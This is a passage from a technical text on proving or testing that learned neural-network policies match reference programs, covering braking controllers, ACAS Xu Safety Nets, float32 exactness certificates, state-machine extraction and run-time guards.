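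Splitting the slice after a gap of 34 solves this with two more checks, because both scores are at least 0 in one part and below 0 in the other. If the right place to cut isn't known, a tool could halve each undecided part, which takes ten more checks. The number of parts grows quickly with more inputs. Halving the range of each of the seven ACAS Xu variables produces 128 parts, and halving them again produces 16,384. The tool can instead split on whether one ReLU unit is on or off, which makes that unit exact in each part, but each further unit can double the number of cases.

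Tighter bounds can reduce the need to split. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that tracks the difference between two networks through every layer, so errors shared by both can cancel. For checks that outputs stay within a tolerance, it was typically more than ten times faster than other tools in eight of nine comparisons. It didn't help with top-1 equivalence. They attribute this to a basic limit of the approach, since close scores can still rank the actions differently.

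Extra precision takes time, so it makes sense to use it only where needed. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, divides the time between two control decisions into 10 segments and bounds the movement in each. If the result looks unsafe, it repeats the calculation with 100 segments.

A longer time limit helps only if the check ran out of time, and even then the gain may be small. If each additional undecided ReLU unit doubles the running time, doubling the limit allows only one more. Giving the checker better information can help more. On a smaller version of the car-following task, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds when it didn't record the states from which a collision was unavoidable. The average fell to 29 seconds when it learned those states as it ran, and to 3 seconds when it had the complete set from the start.

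### When ReachECO gives up

ReachECO returns UNKNOWN only when its backward search for a safe action reaches the start of a run and fails there, in one of two ways:

- None of the actions it tries from a starting region leads to a run that it can confirm as safe.
- Requirements that go back to the start conflict. For example, two starting regions may lie in the same cell of the controller, where one needs the car to brake and the other needs it to speed up. The controller can take only one action per cell.

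The braking example would produce the first kind of failure if it required that no collision ever happen. A collision is already certain from the permitted start (30, 9, 0), so no repair exists. A person can easily prove this, but the method would return UNKNOWN.

At other times a repair may exist, but the method may miss it because its approximate regions include dangerous states that the system can't reach, or because it tried too few actions. With a larger starting region in the car-following task, searching over 11 possible actions became infeasible, but the method still found a repair when it considered only full braking as a new action. If the exhaustive version returns UNKNOWN and none of its searches times out, the result comes close to proving that no controller with the same cells and actions could pass the check with those approximations.

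### Targeted tests and human review

When a proof fails, the question it left open can be used to design a test. Si and Zhang created 544 pairs of Scratch programs by altering real projects. They labelled a pair as different only if a run showed the difference. In 88 cases, an alteration might have changed a program's behaviour but random runs showed no change, so they kept these cases separate as ambiguous.

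For each UNKNOWN result, ScratchLens recorded which part of the program was affected, what it couldn't prove, and what kind of run might resolve it. For example, a script may send a message and wait for another script to finish its response. Removing the wait matters only if the response is slow enough for the first script to get ahead of it. A random run may never produce that timing, but a targeted run can put extra load on the second script to slow it down.

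Targeted scenarios revealed real differences in 14 of the 88 cases. The five-scenario tester had classified 11 of those 14 as equivalent. The other 74 cases remain UNKNOWN. Some are probably equivalent, such as those where the response always finishes quickly. Others may differ in ways the recordings didn't capture.

The perfect score on the other 444 pairs excludes the ambiguous pairs, which include many of the hardest ones. Across all 532 pairs, ScratchLens reached a verdict on 458, or 86 per cent.

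Si and Zhang suggest sending remaining UNKNOWNs to a person. ScratchLens is meant for tutoring, where a false claim of equivalence makes a student stop looking for a bug that is still there, while an unnecessary review only takes time. The record of what remains unproven shows the reviewer what to check.

Nafis also used human review for 44 groups of patches that tests had failed to refute. Two people independently judged these and 60 older cases, included as a check, and agreed on all 104. Unlike a test, a reviewer can judge a patch to be correct, and the review settled one of the open comparisons. But reviewers are slow and can make mistakes, and this review had only two, one of them Nafis.

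### Safety Nets: falling back on the reference

A developer can also use the learned policy only where its agreement is proved. In the braking example, the controller could call the reference program for the 300 states in the two refuted slices and the UNKNOWN one, and use the learned policy for the other 1,700. It would then match the reference in all 2,000 states without any repair. But the reference program, or its answers for those 300 states, would have to remain available.

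Safety Nets apply this idea to aircraft collision avoidance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the original design for ACAS Xu, from 2021:

1. Divide the state space into boxes along the grid of the lookup table.
2. Use a fast tool with approximate bounds to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box are consistent with the table's.
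3. Give the undecided boxes to slower, more exact solvers.
4. Store the table's entries for every box where agreement remains unconfirmed.
5. In flight, look for the current state in the stored boxes first, and use the network only if it isn't there.

The method treats an UNKNOWN box like a refuted one, so an inconclusive check increases memory use but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The study covered a small part of the system, with fixed aircraft speeds and 304,000 boxes.

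For their own study, Christensen and colleagues used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. Instead of proving agreement over boxes, they ran the networks at every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever the network was wrong. This leaves no UNKNOWNs, because each point either matches or doesn't. The results were:

| System | Grid points | Correct without fallback | Networks | Stored advisories | Total |
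|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65 per cent | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77 per cent | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems match the table at every grid point. A less accurate network would give the same guarantee but need more stored advisories. In VCAS, the network is wrong at just over 2 per cent of grid points, and the advisories stored for those points take up more than 99 per cent of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

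The study compares these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that table belongs to a much larger system. A fairer comparison is with a plain table for the same grid that stores the advisory in one byte per point. This would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net as built. On these figures, only the proposed compact format for VCAS would save memory. The networks may be more worthwhile for the full system, whose grid would be far larger, but the study did not test that.

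Checking points instead of boxes also weakens the guarantee. The 2021 design proves agreement throughout each box left to the network. The 2026 version rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory, while the original table-based systems interpolate the scores between points. The 2026 version and the original systems can therefore give different advisories between grid points, even though every check passed.

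## What agreement inside a bounded envelope shows

Like the grid-point comparison for the 2026 Safety Nets, every equivalence check covers only some cases. Its *envelope* is the stated set of conditions under which it compared the two policies. For the braking controller, the envelope has six parts:

| Part of the envelope | In the braking example | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | Gaps from 0 to 99, speeds from 0 to 9 | A speed of 10 |
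| Start states | Any gap and speed, with b = 0 | A restart while the vehicle is braking |
| Horizon | 20 steps in the sampled runs | A disagreement at step 30 |
| Memory | The flag b | A copy that also counts its steps |
| Environment version | The obstacle stands still | The obstacle moves away |
| Arithmetic | Exact whole numbers | A network that rounds its sums |

A developer wants to know what the copy will do in use. Getting from a passed check to that conclusion takes four premises:

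1. Inside the envelope, the copy and the reference program always act alike.
2. The copy in use computes the same actions as the copy in the check.
3. The system in use follows the same rules as the system in the check.
4. Nothing that happens in use lies outside the envelope.

A complete check proves that the learned policy and the reference program act alike inside the envelope, while a sampled check only bounds how often they differ. Neither is evidence about the arithmetic, the rules or the states that the learned policy will encounter in use.

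### A speed that the check never covered

Suppose a developer repairs the braking controller, and the new version replaces any speed above 9 with 9 before it computes the threshold. This changes nothing at speeds up to 9, so the copy agrees with the reference program in all 2,000 states.

Later, the manufacturer fits a stronger engine, which raises the maximum speed to 10. If the reference program computes D(v) from its formula, then at speed 10 with b = 0 it brakes at gaps up to D(10) + 2 = 57. The copy still uses D(9) + 2 = 47, so the two differ at the ten gaps from 48 to 57. At (48, 10, 0), the reference program brakes and stops with a gap of 3. The copy waits one step, starts braking at a gap of 38 and hits the obstacle at speed 4. All 42 permitted starts at speed 9 with a gap of 58 or more lead to one of the ten states where the two differ.

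A copy without the clipping would have given the same results in the original check, so no analysis of those results could reveal which of the two copies the developer had. To find out, the tester would have to read the code or test at speed 10.

A change in the environment can also cause disagreement when every number stays in range. If a developer corrects the copy only at (39, 8, 1), no run reaches the seven remaining disagreements as long as the obstacle stands still. But if the obstacle is another vehicle that moves 3 units further away at each step, braking at (47, 9, 0) leads to (42, 8, 1) instead of (39, 8, 1), and the copy and the reference program disagree at (42, 8, 1). A copy that agreed in all 2,000 states would still act like the reference program in whichever of them the new rules produced. Checking states that the reference program never reaches therefore protects the result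 against changes in the environment.

### Proving that rounding makes no difference

Neural networks usually compute in float32, which rounds numbers to about seven significant digits. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries. For example, float32 can't store 16,777,217. If a computer starts from 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice, it rounds back down each time and ends at 16,777,216. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 16,777,218. Running a network on every possible input therefore proves how it behaves on one machine, but not necessarily on another.

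Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, prove a condition under which the order makes no difference. Float32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. Take a unit with whole-number weights wⱼ, inputs xⱼ and a constant term c, and add up the sizes of its terms, ignoring minus signs:

M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |c|.

If M is at most 2²⁴, no partial sum can exceed 2²⁴, so the computer never rounds. The same argument works for fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 3/8, if M is counted in multiples of the smallest fraction. When every unit in every layer meets this condition for every input, the float32 network gives the same results as exact arithmetic. Testing every input on one machine then proves that the results hold on any machine that uses standard float32 or a wider format and rounds to the nearest value.

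Networks written by language models often meet this condition easily, because most of their weights are small whole numbers or simple fractions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to 15 networks that a language model had written from plain-language specifications, without training data. They certified 12 as exact on every input in a stated domain. One of these gives the weekday for any date from 1600 to 2399. Its answer was one day off for every date until they changed a constant from 4 to 5.

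Most of the 12 certificates show that the network gives the specified output for every input. The tic-tac-toe certificate instead shows that the network never loses, which is a claim about outcomes that a different policy could also satisfy.

Of the other three networks, two decode noisy signals or detect motion. No method is always right on these tasks, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the networks with the best statistical rule. The third network computes income tax. With exact arithmetic, it is within about 2 cents of the correct tax for incomes up to $2 million. But some of its weights, such as 0.01, can't be stored exactly in binary, and allowing for rounding raises the proven limit on the error to $1.90. The increase comes mainly from adding 30 and subtracting it again to switch between two types of taxpayer. When the additions were done in one particular order, the largest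 error at any whole-dollar income was only 18 cents.

Some domains were too large to enumerate directly. One network applies the Luhn checksum to 16-digit card numbers, which gives 10¹⁶ possible inputs. The checker works through the number one digit at a time, tracking the running totals inside the network and the remainder that the correct checksum would have. When two partial card numbers share both, the same remaining digits must lead to the same verdict, so the checker follows only one of them. It found 145 distinct combinations and finished in 0.1 seconds.

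Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared the certificates with random testing. They made 800 single-weight changes across four networks, 567 of which made a network inexact. The certificates identified all 567, while random tests, each using 20,000 inputs, missed 42 of them. Twenty-nine of the missed changes were in a network that routes internet addresses, where one faulty unit may affect only a small group of addresses.

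To rule out memorised solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 was given 30 new specifications with random details, such as calendars with unusual months. It wrote one network for each, and 25 were provably exact. The other five computed tax and were within 11 cents at every whole dollar in one test run. If tax errors of up to a dollar count as a pass, Claude passed all 30, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23. The specifications were still new versions of familiar kinds of task, and all the networks were small.

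### Where the certified networks stop being exact

A certificate also shows where its guarantee ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the conditions for each network, what happens outside them, and a cheap check, or *guard*, that detects such cases:

| Network | Conditions | Result outside them | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculator, address routing, card checksum, tic-tac-toe | Correctly encoded input; legal positions for tic-tac-toe | None listed | Check the encoding |
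| Weekday | A real date from 1600 to 2399 | Some weekday, with no warning | Validate the date |
| Roman numerals | A standard numeral from 1 to 3,999 | A value from the usual rule for adding symbols | Check the numeral's form |
| Sudoku checker | Every cell filled | "Invalid" for incomplete grids | Count the filled cells |
| Income tax | Income up to $2 million, one of two filing statuses | Growing errors | Flag higher incomes |
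| Chess check detector | One piece per square, one white king, kings not adjacent | Possible false check | Test these conditions |
| Hydrogen counter for molecules | Whole-number bonds within each atom's limit | No hydrogens for an atom with too many bonds | Compare the bonds with the limit |
| Shortest paths | Edge lengths from 1 to 5, enough rounds | 4,096 for every longer distance | Flag an output of 4,096 |
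| Distance through a maze | More rounds than the longest distance, and at most 1.39 million | The number of rounds, for every longer distance | Flag an output equal to the number of rounds |
| Gene finder | Only the letters A, C, G and T, read from the first letter | "Not in a gene" for unknown letters | Check the letters |

The shortest-path network shows how precise such a limit can be. It finds distances from a source point in a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each point has a closeness score, which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 for every other point. In each round, the network updates every point by subtracting the length of each connecting edge from that neighbour's score, then keeping the highest of these results and the point's own score. The distance it outputs for each point is 4,096 minus the point's final score.

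After t rounds, a point's score is

max(0, 4,096 − dₜ),

where dₜ is the length of the shortest route from the source with at most t edges. The formula is true at the start. If it is true after one round, it is also true after the next, because any route with one more edge arrives through a neighbour. The proof only requires the network to keep the larger of two numbers correctly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this for all of the roughly 17 million pairs that can occur. The result covers graphs of every size, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of points minus one.

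Scores can't fall below 0, so the output can't exceed 4,096. On a chain whose edges each have length 5, the 819th point from the source is 4,095 away, and the network gets it right. The 820th is 4,100 away, but the network outputs 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this failure before they ran the network. They also predicted that on a chain whose edges each have length 1, the first wrong answer would be at the 4,097th point. Both predictions were correct, although the only record of them is the researchers' own log.

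The network had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 points. Those tests could not have revealed the limit, because the longest possible distance in such a graph is 199 × 5 = 995.

### When the arithmetic changes

The float32 proof does not cover narrower formats. The maze network is exact for over a million rounds in float32, but on a corridor of 40 cells it first went wrong at round 684 in float16 and at round 88 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. The proof also does not apply if a software library uses certain shortcuts to compute convolutions (sums over small patches of an image), because the shortcuts produce different intermediate values.

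This can happen without anyone changing the network. Many graphics processors speed up convolutions with TF32, a format that keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of 24, and the software library PyTorch does this by default. Lehmann found that TF32 changed the decisions of 11 of 60 game-playing networks written by language models. Decisions changed at 355 of the 3,666 steps tested, or 9.7 per cent. In separate experiments, written networks solved 70 per cent of the practice levels at full precision and 56 per cent with TF32.

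Lehmann attributes the changes to large weights and exact cancellations. With 11 significant binary digits, for example, a weight of 4,097 rounds to 4,096. A unit meant to compute 4,097 − 4,096 then returns 0 instead of 1, and the next layer may multiply that error by another large weight. Adding random noise of about one ten-millionth of the typical weight, close to float32's rounding error, cut success on new levels from 51 to 31 per cent.

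Ties between actions are also sensitive to implementation. Two full-precision implementations of these networks agreed on 99.7 per cent of 3,513 decisions and disagreed only where actions were tied. A tester should therefore run the equivalence check on the same hardware, software and settings that the copy will use, or prove that any differences have no effect.

### Bounded checks that cover runs of any length

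A check of single steps can cover runs of any length if every permitted starting state is in the checked set and every step from a state in that set ends in it. The first state of any run is then in the set, and so is each state after it, so the policies agree throughout. The proof for the shortest-path network uses the same kind of induction.

A vehicle that starts in one of the 2,000 braking states stays within them, because the rules keep the speed between 0 and 9 and the gap between 0 and 99. Checking that the two policies choose the same action in each of these states therefore proves that they also agree at every later step. This argument fails with the stronger engine, because a vehicle at (60, 9, 0) now speeds up to 10 and leaves the set.

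The gene finder has a memory, so its proof has to cover every state the memory can reach. It reads DNA three letters at a time, which gives 64 possible inputs per step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from an empty memory, tried every input, and found only three memory states. They checked all 3 × 64 = 192 combinations, so the proof covers DNA of every length.

If the tester can't see the copy's memory, a limit on the number of its internal states can take the place of a full search. Engineers use this idea in conformance testing, where they check whether a device behaves like a model with a finite number of states. Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, extend it to inputs with infinitely many possible values, such as every whole number. The tester needs to know:

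- a finite list of conditions that the copy might use to choose its action;
- a finite list of formulas that it might use to compute its output;
- a maximum number of internal states that behave differently;
- a reliable way to reset the copy before each test.

The tester then picks a small set of representative inputs. Whenever a condition in the reference program and a possible condition in the copy can both be true, the set must include an input that makes both true. If two output formulas can differ when both conditions are true, the set must also include such an input where they differ.

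In the braking example, the inputs can be gap and speed, with no upper limits, and the internal state is the flag b. Suppose the copy can use only the two threshold conditions, g ≤ D(v) + 2 and g ≤ D(v) + 6, and their negations. At speed 5 the thresholds are 17 and 21, so gaps of 10, 20 and 30 cover every possible combination of the conditions. A gap of 20 also reveals the value of b, because the reference program brakes there only if b = 1.

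If the copy has at most two distinct internal states, a standard test method needs only five sequences of gaps, all at speed 5, with a reset before each:

- 20, 20
- 30, 20
- 10, 10, 20
- 10, 20, 20
- 10, 30, 20

If the copy agrees with the reference program on all 13 decisions, it agrees on every sequence of gaps and speeds, however long the sequence and however large the numbers.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from 13 decisions, and it depends mostly on the assumptions. The original faulty controller also passes these tests because it is correct at speed 5, and the copy that clips speed at 9 passes too. Neither contradicts the theorem, because both use conditions that the tester left off the list. If the tester adds the rule "ignore the flag at speeds 8 and 9" to the list, the representative inputs must include a case such as a gap of 40 at speed 8, and the tests then find the fault.

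The limit on internal states matters as much. If the copy might have ten more states than the reference program, the tests have to include every sequence of up to ten extra inputs. With three representative inputs, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of length ten alone. Huang and Peleska suggest finding the limit by analysing the source code, which works better for a copy written as an ordinary program than for a network with many real-valued memory units.

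### Rounding the inputs of a collision-avoidance network

For continuous inputs, a developer can make the domain finite by changing the copy. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of networks that imitate a collision-avoidance table like that of ACAS Xu. With the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation fixed, five inputs remain: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The step rounds each to the nearest value in the table, which leaves

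32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

possible inputs. Running the larger of two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. Since every real input rounds to one of these, the results cover the whole continuous range. The tester can use the same software as the aircraft, so the results already include any rounding errors in the network's arithmetic.

Checking a single safety property required running the same network on only 60 of these inputs, which took 0.002 seconds. An established verifier took 171 seconds to analyse the network without rounding.

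Exhaustive checking finds every disagreement but doesn't remove any. The larger network recommended the same action as the table for 98.54 per cent of the inputs and a different action for the remaining 12,600 or so. Rounding also limits the policy, because two aircraft positions that round to the same point must get the same advisory.

Outside the table's range, the rounding rule acts like the clipped speed in the braking example. The largest distance in the table is 56,000, so the network would treat an intruder at 80,000 as if it were at 56,000. The exhaustive check would show which action the network takes, but not whether that action is right at 80,000.

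### A machine recovered from a network

A tester can extract a simple state machine from a network and check the machine instead of the network. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested whether a language model could extract such a machine from the weights alone. Each network had 1,218 weights and played a repeated game, choosing one of two actions in each round based on the opponent's earlier actions. Each network implemented a small machine such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action.

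Crayton checked whether each machine the model recovered agreed with the network after each of the 2,047 sequences of up to ten opponent actions, including the empty sequence. In 62 of 66 replies, a mid-sized DeepSeek model gave a machine that agreed with the network after every sequence.

Two policies that agree to depth ten might still differ on longer sequences. A machine that cooperates after up to ten opponent actions and then always defects would match "always cooperate" on all 2,047 sequences. By a standard result, if two such machines have m and n states, agreement on every sequence of up to m + n − 2 inputs proves that they always agree. The machine that starts to defect has 12 states and "always cooperate" has one, so the required depth is 11.

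To rule out such coincidences, Crayton also compared the structure of each recovered machine with the smallest version of the machine the network was meant to implement. In 61 of the 62 cases, the two were the same apart from the numbering of their states, which proves that they act alike on sequences of any length.

Crayton compared each network with its intended machine only up to a fixed depth. For the networks trained by gradient descent, which have 32 real-valued memory units, agreement up to that depth doesn't rule out a difference in a longer game.

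*Differentiable Exact Learning* treats these claims separately. Its networks learn procedures such as long addition by imitating a hand-written program that, at each step, reads a symbol, writes one and moves on a grid. The training data include what the program read and did, but not its internal state.

The networks trained on additions of up to three digits and multiplications of up to five. In sampled tests, they made every move correctly on additions of 5,000 digits and multiplications of 1,000, the longest tested. The tests at each length used ten random pairs of numbers, as well as numbers made of a single repeated digit. The repeated digits matter because random numbers rarely produce a carry that runs through hundreds of digits. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had worked on random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training but failed on cases such as long carries.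 Ten successes at one length are weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

The study uses proofs to cover inputs of any length. In one type of network, each possible change of internal state has a probability, and treating the most likely change as certain gives an ordinary state machine. The study's eight equivalence proofs apply to state machines extracted in this way. They cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a program that can simulate any other program.

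The network itself is harder to prove correct because it may assign a little probability to the wrong changes. If 99.99 per cent goes to the right change at each step, only about 37 per cent (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) has followed the right path throughout after 10,000 steps. The network may still act correctly, but a proof has to show that the errors never add up to a wrong action. The researchers prove this only under assumptions about the network's stability, which they support with experiments. A developer who uses the extracted machine instead of the network doesn't need those assumptions.

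### Guards at run time

If a developer can't be sure that inputs will stay inside the envelope, the system can check them at run time. In the braking example, it would check that the gap is between 0 and 99 and the speed is between 0 and 9. This check can be part of the network. For example, the unit relu(v − 9) outputs 0 at every whole-number speed up to 9 and 1 at a speed of 10. The unit has to read the speed before any clipping, because the clipped speed is never above 9.

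When the guard detects a problem, the system needs a fallback. It can call the reference program, if that is still available and its behaviour outside the envelope is acceptable. Otherwise it can take a default action, such as braking. That may be safe, but the system may then disagree with the reference program, which doesn't always brake.

Some guards check the output instead of the input. The shortest-path network's guard catches all distances beyond the limit but also raises a false alarm when the true distance is exactly 4,096. The weekday network returns an ordinary weekday for 31 February, so only a check of the date itself can catch the error.

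Range checks can't detect every departure from the envelope. In the example with the moving obstacle, the state (42, 8, 1) is within every permitted range, but no run reached it under the old rules. To catch this, the guard would have to compare each new state with the one the old rules predict. Braking from (47, 9, 0) should reduce the gap to 39, so a gap of 42 shows that the environment has changed.

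A change in arithmetic also leaves the inputs looking normal. Running a few cases with known answers whenever the system starts can catch such a change. For the shortest-path network, a single edge of length 5 is enough to reveal the use of float16. That format can't store the correct closeness score, 4,091, and rounds it to 4,092, so the distance comes out as 4 instead of 5. The maze network needs a test of several hundred rounds because its float16 errors start late.
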